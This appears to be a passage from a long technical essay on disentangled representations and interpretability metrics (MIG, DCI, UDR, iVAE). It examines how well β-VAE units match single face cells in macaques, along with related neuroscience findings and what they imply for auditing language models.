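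Together with a third score for prediction error, these are known as the DCI scores (disentanglement, completeness, informativeness). The differences are easiest to see on idealised codes for age and width with three units available:

| Code | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit for age, one for width, one unused | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Age copied into two units, width in the third | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 |
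| Age and width packed into one unit, two unused | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Units for $a+w$ and $a-w$, one unused | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |

In the packed code, a single activation might be ten times the age bracket plus the width bracket, so 32 means the third age bracket and the second width bracket. This code gets a perfect MIG score. An auditor who wants to name each unit would care much more about DCI disentanglement, and wouldn't mind the duplicate age unit.

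All six measures need the true factors. The 2017 measure and FactorVAE's refinement of it also need someone to hold one factor fixed and vary the rest, which is easy when a program draws the pictures. The others need a table of factor values for existing pictures, and the study used at least 10,000 pictures per model. Locatello and colleagues found that the scores became noticeably less stable with only 100.

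Text has no such table. A person can label paragraphs by language or topic, but nobody has a complete list of the independent factors that generate a paragraph, so nobody can compute a valid MIG for a language model. Even for pictures, more than one list can be reasonable. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, give the example of colour, which people can describe equally well by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue. A model that learned one set of axes would score lower if the test assumed the other.

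### Seeds, settings and methods

Locatello and colleagues found that the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in models' scores on average. Adding the penalty strength raised this to 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, and a run with a bad setting often outscored one with a good setting because it had a luckier seed.

The results behind these averages vary a lot. The choice of method explained 1% of the variance in one score on Cars3D, a set of car pictures, but 89% of the variance in the same score on a version of dSprites with patches of Munch's *The Scream* in the background. The method therefore matters in some cases, but none was consistently best across datasets. Two teams that trained the same β-VAE on the same pictures could easily end up with one readable model and one unreadable one, which is a serious problem for an audit because it needs stable results.

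The measures mostly agreed on which models were better. Five of the six correlated strongly on dSprites and two of its variants, and mildly on the other datasets. The exception was Modularity, which checks whether each unit is informative about at most one factor. Even so, scores for particular models could differ widely between measures. In the extended study, Locatello and colleagues picked out two models of simple rendered scenes whose traversals looked about equally clean. MIG scored them 0.66 and 0.33, whereas DCI disentanglement scored them 0.77 and 0.94, reversing the order. The researchers explain that MIG actually measures completeness, as the packed code above illustrates. They also found that changing only the technique for estimating how units relate to factors could change a measure's rankings.

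Another result from Locatello and colleagues is mild evidence against the idea that systems which learn well will come to have readable units. They trained classifiers to recover the true factors from each model's units, and divided the accuracy with 100 examples by the accuracy with 10,000. If disentangled codes make later learning more efficient, better disentangled models should have higher ratios, but they did not reliably have them. If readable units don't help a system learn from fewer examples, there is less reason to expect it to develop them. The evidence is only mild because few of the models disentangled well, and other researchers have found that disentanglement has benefits for fairness and for abstract visual reasoning.

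The study covered only images, mostly synthetic, and one architecture, and it varied no setting except the penalty. Another architecture might have done better. But the true factors were few, independent and evenly distributed, which is about as favourable as data get, so I expect real photographs, and especially text, to be harder.

### Picking a good model without labels

A large spread between seeds would be tolerable if people could train fifty models and keep the best, but they would need a way to recognise the best one without labels. Locatello and colleagues compared disentanglement with quantities already computed during training, such as the reconstruction error and the KL divergence, and found no clear relationship.

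They also tried choosing the method and penalty strength on a dataset with known factors and using the same settings on another dataset. They compared the resulting model with one picked at random, which a useless choice would beat about half the time. When only the seed changed, the informed choice did at least as well in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the measure changed too. Good settings carried over between dSprites and its coloured version but hardly anywhere else. Even a perfect choice of settings would not solve the problem of telling a good seed from a bad one.

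Duan and colleagues responded with Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), which assumes that disentangled representations are similar to one another, while entangled ones differ. If that is right, a model whose representation resembles those the same model learns from other random seeds is probably disentangled.

To compute UDR, they train several models that differ only in seed, run the same pictures through all of them, and compare every unit of one model with every unit of another. Order and sign don't matter, since one model may store age in unit 3 and another may store it upside down in unit 7. Each informative unit then gets the score

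$$\frac{r^2}{\sum_b R_b},$$

where $R_b$ is its similarity to unit $b$ of the other model and $r$ is the largest of these similarities. A unit with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.81/1.0 = 0.81. If the other model's axes lay at 45°, the similarities might be 0.7 and 0.7, and the unit would get 0.49/1.4 = 0.35. Averaging over the informative units of both models gives a score for the pair, and a model's UDR is the median over its pairs.

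Duan and colleagues tested this on 5,400 models. UDR's ranking had an average correlation of 0.54 with the rankings from four measures that use the true factors, or 0.60 when the comparison also included models with different settings. The four measures had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another, so UDR matched them nearly as well as they matched each other, without using any labels. Five comparisons per model were enough for a usable ranking. Higgins and colleagues later found that β-VAEs with higher UDR scores also matched single macaque neurons better.

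This is an impressive answer to the claim that selection needs labels, but it depends on several assumptions:

- **Agreement means disentanglement.** Duan and colleagues justify this with the work of Rolínek and colleagues, in which the diagonal posterior keeps pulling VAEs towards the same axes. They warn that it may not hold for other kinds of model, which matters for sparse autoencoders, since these also find partly different features from different seeds.
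- **The shared axes are the useful ones.** On pictures like those that Zietlow and colleagues altered, all the models might agree on axes that no person would name, and UDR would have no way to detect it.
- **Good models have company.** One disentangled model among forty-nine entangled ones will get a low score, because it agrees with none of them.
- **Factors are continuous, single numbers that run in one direction.** Size fits this description. Rotation, which returns to its starting point, does not fit so well.

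UDR also tends to favour models that capture fewer factors more cleanly. That works against the coverage an audit needs.

### Identifiability with extra information

A more fundamental reply is to change the data the method receives. A model is identifiable if its true factors are the only ones that could have produced the data, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling them. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes the main way to recover this property in the nonlinear case, which is to observe an auxiliary variable alongside the data, such as a time index, a segment label, or an experimental condition. The factors must be independent of one another given the auxiliary variable, and their distributions must change enough as it changes.

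Faces show why this helps. Suppose the photographs come in two albums. In the school album ages vary little and widths vary a lot, with variances of 1 and 4. In the family album the variances are 4 and 1. Within each album, age and width are independent. For the rotated pair,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u,v) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(a) - \mathrm{Var}(w)}{2},$$

which is −1.5 in the school album and +1.5 in the family album. If the albums are equally large and have the same averages, these cancel out in the pooled photographs, and the rotated axes look fine. Anyone who knows which album each photograph came from can see that $u$ and $v$ are correlated within both albums, and can reject them.

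*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) turned this idea into a general method. The method trains a classifier to distinguish true pairs of data and auxiliary variable from pairs with the auxiliary variable shuffled. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to VAEs. Its model, iVAE, replaces the fixed prior with one that depends on the auxiliary variable, so each album would have its own prior. The paper proves that, given unlimited data and a few technical conditions, iVAE recovers each factor, though the factors may be in a different order and their scales may be stretched.

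Two albums are enough to rule out one rotation, but ruling out every nonlinear mixing of the factors takes more. With $n$ factors and $k$ changing parameters per factor, the proof requires $nk+1$ suitably different values of the auxiliary variable. For ten factors whose means and variances both change, that is 21 albums. The kind of change also matters. If the factors are Gaussian and only their means shift between albums, the variances never differ, so the covariance above can stay at zero and the rotation is not ruled out.

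Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on artificial data with five sources, 40 segments and 1,000 samples per segment. They matched each recovered unit to a source and averaged the correlations. iVAE scored above 95%, while β-VAE, β-TCVAE and an ordinary VAE failed to recover the sources. The comparison favored iVAE, since the data satisfied its assumptions and only iVAE was given the segment labels, but it does show how much difference the labels make. The team later withdrew its claim to have proved the result for discrete observations, although its experiments suggest that recovery is possible there too. The activations inside a language model are continuous, although the text it processes is discrete.

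Recent work has extended the theory. *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (2025) studies sources that each have their own auxiliary variable. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) examines how much data these methods need, which the earlier guarantees did not specify.

Other results restrict the mixing process instead of using auxiliary information. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) requires the sources to affect the observations in sufficiently different ways. An older proposal requires different factors to change the picture in perpendicular directions, which is very close to what β-VAE's training encourages. According to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, this rules out the standard counterexamples from 1999, but nobody knows whether it is enough by itself to guarantee the right axes. It therefore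 partly explains β-VAE's successes but does not guarantee that the method will work in general.

Manring and Huang prove identifiability from a different kind of structure, assuming that the decoder is very smooth and that the density of the factors has a sharp corner. One example is the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to $e^{-|z|}$. For two such factors, the joint density has creases along the two axes. A 45° rotation would move the creases onto the diagonals, where the density of independent Laplace factors has none, and a smooth remix of the factors can't remove them. On photographs of celebrities, their method recovered several interpretable factors. They caution that when the factors have a bounded range, a smooth network can come very close to a remix that the proof rules out, so the theoretical guarantee may be of little use in practice.

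Applying any of this to a language model would require both a good auxiliary variable and a way to handle superposition. Text comes with many candidate variables, such as its date, author or source, but topic and tone probably remain correlated even within one author's work. Manring and Huang's theorem, like iVAE's, does not cover superposition because it allows no more factors than there are observed numbers. Sparse autoencoders do allow for superposition, which is partly why Manring and Huang treat them as a separate line of research.

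## Matching single face cells in macaques to β-VAE units

Photographs of real faces aren't labeled with their true factors, so nobody can compute a MIG or DCI score for a model trained on them. In the 2021 study, Higgins and colleagues instead compared β-VAE units with single cells in the brains of monkeys that had looked at the same photographs. The comparison only makes sense if a single cell tracks something fairly simple about a face, and there was already good evidence that it does.

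### Face cells and their axes

The macaque brain has several small regions, called face patches, where many cells fire much more for faces than for other things. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) recorded 205 cells from these patches in two monkeys. To find out what each cell responded to, they needed to be able to describe any face as a list of numbers.

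The researchers started with 200 front-facing photographs and marked 58 landmarks on each face by hand. The landmarks' positions gave the face's shape. They then warped every photograph so that its landmarks sat in the average positions. The remaining differences between the pictures were in the face's appearance, roughly its surface pattern of light and dark. Principal component analysis reduced shape and appearance to 25 numbers each, so every face became a point in a 50-dimensional space, and any point could be turned back into a picture. The researchers drew 2,000 new faces at random from this space and showed each one to the monkeys three to five times.

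A cell's firing rate turned out to be close to a weighted sum of the face's numbers. A later paper on the same part of the brain, *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, gives the rule as

$$r = \mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c_0,$$

where $r$ is the cell's response, $\mathbf{f}$ lists the face's numbers, $\mathbf{c}$ lists the cell's weights and $c_0$ is a constant. The weights pick out one direction in face space, the cell's preferred axis, and the response depends only on how far along that axis the face lies.

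Suppose three numbers were enough to describe a face, and a cell had weights (2, 0, −1) and a constant of 10. The face (1, 0, 0) would give a response of 2 + 10 = 12. The face (2, 5, 2) would give 4 − 2 + 10, which is also 12, even though the two faces might look nothing alike. Chang and Tsao tested this prediction while still recording from a cell. They worked out its axis, then showed the monkey newly generated faces that varied along the axis and at right angles to it. The response changed along the axis but hardly changed at right angles to it.

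This counted against the idea that some of these cells represent particular individuals. A cell tuned to one person should respond less to any face that differs from that person's, whatever the direction of the difference. Chang and Tsao fitted both rules to 32 cells. On average, the axis rule explained 57% of the variance in firing, and distance from a single favoured face explained 42%. Even a perfect rule would have explained only about 71%, because a cell's response to the same picture varies each time it is shown.

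The press treated the result as a breakthrough, and Scientific American claimed in the headline of *How We Save Face* that researchers had cracked the brain's facial-recognition code. Rossion and Taubert (2017) disputed this in a commentary with the same title as the original paper. They pointed out that neuroscientists had long proposed that monkeys recognise individual faces by population coding, and called the one-cell-per-face alternative a straw man. Their objection to the result's novelty is reasonable, but it doesn't dispute the axes themselves.

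An axis can be easy to write down but hard to name, which is a problem for anyone trying to interpret units. Most of the 50 dimensions changed several parts of the face at once. The first shape dimension, for instance, altered the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. The average cell responded to about six of these dimensions, so its axis combined several mixtures of features. Some cells fired for only a few faces, and those faces had no obvious resemblance. The axis rule explains this, since faces can lie at the same point along an axis and differ in every other way. But an investigator who tried to name such a cell by looking for what those faces shared would probably have given up.

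However, the 50 dimensions are only one way to describe faces. A cell that mixes six of them might line up exactly with a single axis of another description, just as a unit for $a+w$ looks mixed only if we describe faces by age and width. The fit of the axis rule also depends heavily on the description. The rule explained only about 30% of the variance when Chang and Tsao used principal components of the raw pixels instead of shape and appearance. So it was worth asking whether a β-VAE, without hand-placed landmarks, would find a description in which single cells each follow one axis.

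### The recordings, the pictures and the models

Higgins and colleagues did not make new recordings. They reused data that Chang, Tsao and two other researchers had published, from 159 neurons in two male macaques. All the neurons were in AM, the anterior medial patch, which Chang and Tsao describe as the last stage of face processing in this part of the brain. A neuron qualified only if it clearly preferred faces. The test was a selectivity index,

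$$\text{FSI} = \frac{\bar n_{\text{face}} - \bar n_{\text{non-face}}}{\bar n_{\text{face}} + \bar n_{\text{non-face}}} > 0.33,$$

where $\bar n$ is the neuron's average response to each kind of picture. A neuron passes if it responds about twice as strongly to faces as to other objects.

The monkeys sat with their heads fixed and earned juice by keeping their eyes on a small spot. Each photograph appeared three to five times, for 150 milliseconds each time, and the researchers counted spikes from 50 to 350 milliseconds after it appeared. This gives one number per neuron per photograph, but it combines early and late spikes and may hide differences between them. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reports that the axes of face cells change about 100 milliseconds after a picture appears. Because the monkeys only had to look, the recordings can show what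 a neuron tracks but not whether the animal uses it. Causal role is the only one of the four things an audit needs for which this study has no evidence.

The 2,100 photographs came from seven public databases. All were grey, cropped, centred and front-facing, in normal light, with no beards, headgear or strong expressions. These restrictions removed most of the usual differences between photographs of people, such as pose, lighting and background. That suits a β-VAE, which tends to use its limited capacity to encode whatever changes the most pixels. If half the people had been looking sideways, some units would presumably have tracked head angle.

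Higgins and colleagues trained 400 β-VAEs, each with 50 latent units, on mirror images of these photographs. They used ten random seeds for each of 40 values of β between 0.5 and 20, then kept the 51 models with the best UDR scores, meaning those that agreed most closely with other models trained with the same β but different seeds. UDR does not use the monkeys' neural data, so this selection could not favour models that matched the neurons by luck. But the headline results describe only the top eighth or so of the β-VAEs by UDR score.

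### The neural alignment score

The study uses an "alignment score" to measure how far single units predict single neurons. The term is unrelated to aligning AI systems with human intentions. For each neuron, the researchers used lasso regression to predict its firing from all of a model's units. Lasso is a form of linear regression that penalises the total size of the weights, so it sets many of them to exactly zero. If one unit is enough to predict the neuron, only that unit should get a large weight.

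The remaining steps compute the completeness score of Eastwood and Williams, with neurons in place of factors and the magnitudes of the lasso weights as importances. A neuron's score is 1 minus the entropy of its shares of weight across the model's $D$ units, with logarithms to base $D$. The score is 1 if a single unit has all the weight and 0 if every unit has the same weight. The model's score is the average of the neurons' scores, weighted by each neuron's total lasso weight.

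Here is how it works for an invented model with three units and four neurons:

| Neuron | Weights on units 1, 2 and 3 | Shares | Neuron's score | Proportion of all weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0.27 |
| D | 0, 0, 0 | none | none | 0 |

The model's score is 0.36 × 1 + 0.36 × 0.49 + 0.27 × 0, or about 0.54.

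None of the units predict neuron D, yet it has no effect on the score. Adding a hundred more neurons like D to the table would leave the score at 0.54. Halving all the weights would also leave it at 0.54, although the units would then predict much less of the firing. So a high score means that when units predict a neuron, one unit does most of the predicting. The score doesn't measure how much of the firing the units predict, which is at least as important for an audit because an audit needs coverage.

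There is a second catch, which comes from the logarithm. $D$ counts all of a model's units, including the ones it doesn't use, and β-VAEs often leave many of their 50 units unused. Take a model that uses only 12 of them. A neuron with equal weights on all 12, about as far from a one-to-one match as that model could get, would still score

$$1 - \frac{\ln 12}{\ln 50} \approx 0.36.$$

A model can therefore get a respectable score just by having few active units. Higgins and colleagues controlled for this with a random baseline as sparse as the trained β-VAEs. The baseline scored significantly lower.

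### One unit for one neuron

The score needs a baseline because even real neurons would not reach 1. Higgins and colleagues drew 50 random subsets of between 10 and 50 of the recorded neurons, treated each subset as if it were a model, and scored it against all 159. If every neuron had a unique role, each neuron in the subset would match only itself and the score would be 1. The score was lower, which the researchers attributed to redundancy among neurons that responded in similar ways.

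The β-VAEs did about as well as these subsets, with no reliable difference between the two (p = 0.43). By this score, a small set of units from a network trained only on some mirror-image photographs matched single neurons about as well as a small set of the monkeys' own neurons did.

Higgins and colleagues then tested whether the single neuron matters at all. They made artificial neurons by mixing the real ones at random, so that each was a weighted average of all 159. A mixture like this normally keeps all the information in the population, and scores from the usual ways of comparing brains with models would barely change. But the β-VAEs' alignment scores fell almost to the level of the sparse random baseline.

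So the units match real neurons much better than they match these mixtures. But the control is rather crude, because all the mixing weights were positive, which made every artificial neuron close to an average of the whole population. With random weights of this kind, any two artificial neurons would have an expected correlation of 2/π, or about 0.64, even if the original neurons were uncorrelated. The real neurons could therefore match the units much better than population averages do and still not be the best possible axes. A gentler control would have been to rotate pairs of neurons by 45 degrees, which mixes each neuron with only one other.

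Alignment was also linked to disentanglement, with a correlation of 0.96 between alignment and UDR across all 400 models. The models whose units were most consistent across seeds were also the ones whose units best matched single neurons. That correlation is remarkably high for two scores that share no data except the photographs, but the number of active units may explain some of it. Raising β leaves fewer units active, which raises the floor of the alignment score, as in the calculation above, and UDR tends to be higher for models that capture fewer factors. I am most reassured by a second analysis, in which Higgins and colleagues compared models with the same β that differed only in their seeds. The relationship held there too, and the number of active units should vary much less among those models.

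The researchers never combined units from different models to improve a result. They also report that the selected models typically arrived at approximately the same representation. This is more stability than the 12,600 models of Locatello and colleagues would lead one to expect, but UDR selects for agreement, so some of that agreement was guaranteed in advance.

### New faces from twelve neurons

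If a unit and a neuron do the same job, either should be able to replace the other. Higgins and colleagues tried this with 62 faces that the monkeys had seen but the models had not.

The researchers first paired each active unit with one neuron, using the 2,100 other faces. An algorithm chose the set of pairs with the highest sum of correlations, and no neuron could appear in two pairs. For each pair, they fitted a straight line that predicts the unit's activation from the neuron's firing. Then, for each of the 62 new faces, they used these lines to convert the paired neurons' firing into unit activations and gave these to the β-VAE's decoder, which drew a face without any input from the β-VAE's encoder.

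With the most disentangled β-VAE, this took 12 neurons. The next-best models, a plain autoencoder and an ordinary VAE, needed 30 and 27. The β-VAE's advantage presumably comes from the form of its code, because no single neuron can predict a unit well if that unit mixes several things that different neurons track. The advantage can't come from having more information or a better decoder, since both of the other models are better at reconstructing faces from their own codes.

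The reconstructed pictures are less decisive. A decoder trained only on front-facing portraits will produce a plausible portrait from almost any code, so a reconstruction is good evidence only if it looks like the right person. Higgins and colleagues asked 300 people to rank the three models' reconstructions of 57 of the faces by how closely they resembled the originals. The raters put the β-VAE ahead of the plain autoencoder but found no significant difference between it and the VAE. DeepMind's announcement went further than these ratings, saying that Higgins and colleagues had produced more accurate and better-looking faces than "the alternative deep generative models". The β-VAE did beat every rival on the numerical measure, the distance between the true unit activations and those predicted from neurons, but the evidence was weakest for its advantage over the plain autoencoder (p ≈ 0.02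 on a one-sided test).

The 62 faces were of new people, but they also came from the same databases as the rest and met the same restrictions. They are a fair test of whether the pairing of cells and units was a fluke, and the result rules that out fairly convincingly. It provides little evidence that the pairing would hold for faces in profile or in hats.

### How readable, and how complete

In DeepMind's announcement, Higgins and colleagues said that the β-VAE's units track attributes people can name, such as a person's age or whether they are smiling. In the study, they tested this by showing 300 people traversals of 11 units, each applied to two different faces. For each unit, participants chose the best description of the change from 17 options, including age, gender, hair length, nose size, smiling and "none of the above".

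On average, 32.1% of people chose the most popular label for a unit. That is a minority, but the chance level reported in the study was 11.82%, so people clearly saw something in common. Agreement ranged from 10.9%, slightly below chance, to 70.5%, and was above 30% for six of the 11 units.

Some of the disagreement is harmless. People split their votes between eye size and eye distance, or between face length, face shape and forehead size, but a label like "something about the eyes" could be good enough for an auditor. Other splits look more like real mixtures. For some units, people voted for both gender and hair length, or both age and hair density. These properties often occur together in photographs of people, so the unit may well have encoded the combination. An auditor who labeled such a unit "gender" would misinterpret its value for a man with long hair.

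The test was also easier than an audit in one way. Participants watched the decoder exaggerate a single unit, whereas an auditor would have to use the unit's label to predict its activation on a new photograph. People might do this well even for units whose names they disagreed about, but the study did not test it.

Higgins and colleagues softened their claim as their evidence changed. Their 2020 preprint, which used 1,100 photographs and had no labelling study, said the units encode "interpretable variables", while the published version said "fairly interpretable variables". Better data might restore some confidence that the units are interpretable. In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, Soulos and Isik (2024) trained disentangling models on faces to study human brain scans, and found that raters could interpret the majority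 of the units. The scans measured whole brain regions rather than single neurons, so they can't confirm the one-to-one match between neurons and units.

Coverage is the weaker point. Higgins and colleagues compared the best single β-VAE unit for each neuron with all 50 units of the active appearance model, the hand-built description of faces by shape and appearance that Chang and Tsao had used. They counted the neurons for which the single unit explained more than half as much variance as the 50 units together. If the 50 units explained 40% of a neuron's variance, for example, the single unit would have to explain more than 20%.

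Higgins and colleagues found that this was true of around 10% of the neurons, or about 16 of the 159. The result is impressive for those neurons, because one number learned by a network explained more than half as much variance as 50 numbers that depended on people placing landmarks by hand. For the other 90%, no single unit did as well. The researchers could not correct for noise in the recordings, so all their percentages of explained variance are too low. But noise lowers the figures for the single unit and the 50 units in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the ratio between them and can't explain the shortfall.

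The β-VAEs also did poorly when all their units were combined, explaining significantly less of the neurons' firing than random subsets of real neurons did. The plain autoencoder, the ordinary VAE, the hand-built model, and principal and independent components of the pixels did not differ significantly from those subsets. This qualifies the study's claim that the units are "equivalent" to a similar number of real neurons. The units are equivalent in how neatly they pair off with neurons, which is what the alignment score measures, but they account for less of the neurons' activity. The alignment score could not have revealed this because neurons like D don't count toward it.

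Higgins and colleagues say that the few units in their models are not enough to describe faces fully. They attribute this to the training data, which consisted of 2,100 pictures, whereas β-VAEs usually train on closer to a million carefully aligned ones. On a more suitable set of faces, the same method found at least twice as many disentangled units, so the 10% could probably rise with better training data. How far it could rise is unknown, because the penalty that disentangles the units also makes the model discard detail.

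### VGG-Face and the other rival models

Every rival model had a lower alignment score than the β-VAEs, with p below 0.01 in each case. Which rivals lost is more informative than the fact that they all did, because each of them differs from a β-VAE in its own way:

| Model | What it learns to do | What it shares with the β-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | Reconstruct the photographs | Architecture and photographs |
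| Ordinary VAE | The same, with β = 1 | Architecture, photographs and form of the objective |
| Small classifier | Tell the 2,100 faces apart | Encoder and photographs |
| VGG-Face | Tell 2,622 people apart | Neither architecture nor photographs |
| Principal and independent components | Find simple patterns in the pixels | Photographs |
| Active appearance model | Describe faces from hand-placed landmarks | Photographs |

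A second, simpler measure also ranked the β-VAEs highest. For each neuron, the researchers divided its highest correlation with any unit by the sum of its correlations with all the active units. A neuron with correlations of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 would get 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Different neurons also tended to pair with different β-VAE units, so the score did not come from a single unit that correlated with every neuron.

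The ordinary VAE is the most useful comparison for working out why β-VAE did well, because the two models differ only in the weight on the penalty. They share an architecture, training photographs and a diagonal posterior, which Rolínek and colleagues showed pulls the units towards particular axes. The VAE's lower score therefore suggests that the extra pressure from a higher β matters for matching neurons. However, the researchers chose the β-VAEs by UDR, which rewards consistent units, and the VAEs by how well they had met their ordinary training objective. Choosing the most consistent VAEs as well would have made the comparison fairer.

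VGG-Face matters most for the larger question about AI. This face-recognition network was trained on 982,803 photographs of 2,622 people, and researchers had already used it to model how brains process faces. By any ordinary standard, it had learned far more about faces than a β-VAE trained on 2,100 pictures. If learning well were enough to give a network units that resemble the cells in a monkey's face patch, VGG-Face should have had them.

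The network aligned worse than the β-VAEs. The researchers first reduced the 4,096 units of its last hidden layer to at most 50 principal components, as earlier studies had done. Each principal component is a mixture of units, so this might have obscured a good match. They therefore also tested the original units, using either a random selection or all 4,096, and the scores were even lower. Chang and Tsao had found a similar result in 2017 with a different network that they trained to identify faces. A random 52 of its output units explained about 30% of the variance in face cells, compared with 57% for the axis rule.

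VGG-Face differs from the β-VAE in architecture, data and objective, so comparing the two can't show which difference was responsible for its worse alignment. The small classifier is a closer comparison because it had the β-VAE's encoder and the same photographs. It learned to tell the 2,100 faces apart with over 95% accuracy, but it also aligned worse than the β-VAE. It had only one photograph of each person, plus copies shifted by a few pixels, so it could have solved its task without learning much about faces. Still, the two classifiers have different weaknesses and both aligned worse, as did the two autoencoders that differed from the β-VAE only in their objective. The simplest explanation is that the disentangling objective made the difference. Higgins and colleagues credit all the design choices together, including the architecture and the training data, but they did not train a β-VAE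 with another architecture, so the evidence that the architecture mattered is weaker.

Language models are usually trained without β-VAE's penalty, and the networks in the study that were trained without it matched the neurons less well. This adds to the doubt about step 3 of the inference from β-VAE to auditing. The monkeys are the only evidence in the study that disentangled units can arise without someone adding the penalty, and nobody knows what objective, if any, a monkey's visual system is optimising.

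VGG-Face's units could still be readable. The alignment score measures how well units match a monkey's neurons, and a unit could match none of the 159 recorded neurons yet track something a person would recognise at once, such as the shape of the nose. Putting VGG-Face's units through the same kind of labelling test would help settle this, but Higgins and colleagues asked their raters only about the β-VAE.

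## Whether the face-cell result extends to other images, moments and networks

Higgins and colleagues described each cell by its response to front-facing portraits, summed over 300 milliseconds. That description might fail for images of other objects, such as handbags, or for a shorter stretch of the same response. The result might also be specific to β-VAEs and monkeys and not extend to other networks. Researchers have tested all three possibilities.

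### Pictures without faces

People often see faces in objects, such as a leather belt with two holes for eyes. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (Sharma, Vinken and colleagues, 2024) used this illusion to find out what face cells respond to. The study recorded from 371 sites in the inferotemporal cortex of eight macaques, the object-recognition region that contains the face patches. Each site picked up several neighbouring neurons, so the results are coarser than single-cell recordings. The monkeys saw 40 faces, 40 other objects, 100 objects with illusory faces, and 100 matching objects without them.

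Sites that preferred real faces also tended to prefer illusory ones, with a correlation of 0.70 in the central part of the region and 0.61 in the anterior part. It would be natural to conclude that the cells detect the same face that a person sees. Three further results count against this:

- **Ratings.** People rated how easily they could see a face in 200 such objects. Their ratings explained between 0 and 2% of the variance in the face-selective sites' responses.
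- **Shuffling.** The researchers cut each picture into quarters and rearranged them. The gap between people's ratings of illusory faces and of matching objects shrank to 15% of its original size. The equivalent gap in the neural responses kept 37% of its size in the central sites and 57% in the anterior ones.
- **Parts.** The quarters containing the "eyes", shown alone, preserved about three quarters of the neural preference but only 16% of the human one.

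So the cells mostly responded to generic object parts, such as dark holes, that happened to serve as eyes. The researchers then tried to predict each site's preference for illusory faces from its responses to ordinary objects, with no real or illusory faces included. They fitted the units of a network trained to categorise objects to those responses. The model's predictions correlated with the observed preferences at 0.71 in the central sites and 0.76 in the anterior ones. Vinken and other members of the group had already shown in 2023 that a cell's tuning to objects predicts how strongly it prefers real faces.

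This is a problem for labels like "hair length". A cell that responds to dark texture above a paler patch would track hair length well among grey, front-facing portraits, but it would also respond to a mushroom with a dark cap. Both descriptions fit the portraits equally well, so only tests with other pictures can distinguish them. The raters in the 2021 study chose labels from a fixed list, so they could not propose the more general description.

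"Dark texture" might not be an adequate description either. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports recordings from two face-selective areas in two macaques looking at natural scenes. Neurons in these areas responded to places where a body implied a face should be, even if something else was there. A description based only on the contents of a small patch of the image would miss this effect.

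### The switch at 100 milliseconds

*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (*Nature*, March 2026) tests whether a cell has a single axis. The researchers showed three macaques up to 2,000 faces and 1,392 other objects, and recorded from two face patches, AM and ML (the middle lateral patch). They described each picture by 60 numbers taken from AlexNet, an early image classifier, and estimated each cell's preferred axis separately for faces and objects.

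If a cell followed a single rule, its face and object axes should have agreed. Averaged over the response, they were almost unrelated in ML, with correlations of 0.16 and −0.07 on the two main dimensions. As a control, the researchers ran the same analysis on AlexNet's own units, which have a single axis by construction, and found that their face and object axes did correlate.

This result is compatible with the finding that responses to objects predict a preference for faces. The cells' object axes all pointed roughly towards the part of the space where faces lie, so they can predict whether a cell prefers faces to objects. But they explained none of the variance in a cell's responses to different faces, so how a cell ranks faces can't be used to predict how it ranks chairs.

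The researchers then repeated the analysis in windows of 20 milliseconds. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the face axis agreed with the object axis. The face axis then changed direction in less than 20 milliseconds across the population. On the two main dimensions, 62% of cells in ML and 57% in AM clearly reversed their tuning, with the reversal coming later in AM. A face that drew a relatively strong response from such a cell at 90 milliseconds might draw a relatively weak one at 130. Responses to objects did not switch in this way.

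The later code seems to be better for telling individuals apart. Before the switch, about 79 dimensions were needed to describe 90% of the variance in the population's responses, compared with 91 after it. A decoder trained to reconstruct faces from the early responses failed completely on the late ones. Many cells acquired new tuning that no single word describes. For example, one cell's new direction ran from close-set eyes, a sharp chin, a masculine appearance and light skin to wide-set eyes, a round chin, a feminine appearance and dark skin.

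The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay says in The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate* that researchers should abandon strict definitions of tuning, in which a cell always responds the same way to certain stimuli. The axis can depend on familiarity as well as time, since *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* had already reported a late change of axis for familiar faces.

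The 2021 match still holds, but the switch makes it harder to interpret. Higgins and colleagues counted spikes in a window that falls mostly after the switch, so the β-VAE units may match the later code, or an average that the cell never follows at any one moment. Counting the same spikes in shorter windows would help show which.

An artificial neuron in a transformer can't switch in quite this way, because it applies the same weights every time. But its inputs depend on the preceding text, so a description that works in one context could still fail in another.

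### Single neurons in people

Recordings from human patients test a different part of the claim, that a face neuron follows a straight axis. *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings of 3,581 neurons from 19 neurosurgical patients. The neurons were in the amygdala and hippocampus, areas involved in emotion and memory. In the main experiment, 12 patients looked at 500 photographs of 50 celebrities.

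The researchers ran the photographs through VGG-Face, the face-recognition network from the 2021 comparison. They compressed its activations into a two-dimensional map on which similar-looking faces lie close together, then looked for neurons that fired unusually often for faces in one region of the map. They found 417 such neurons among the 1,577 active enough to analyse. Each neuron's region covered roughly 2.5 to 11% of the map, and the faces inside it shared a combination of features such as skin tone, eye shape and lip thickness.

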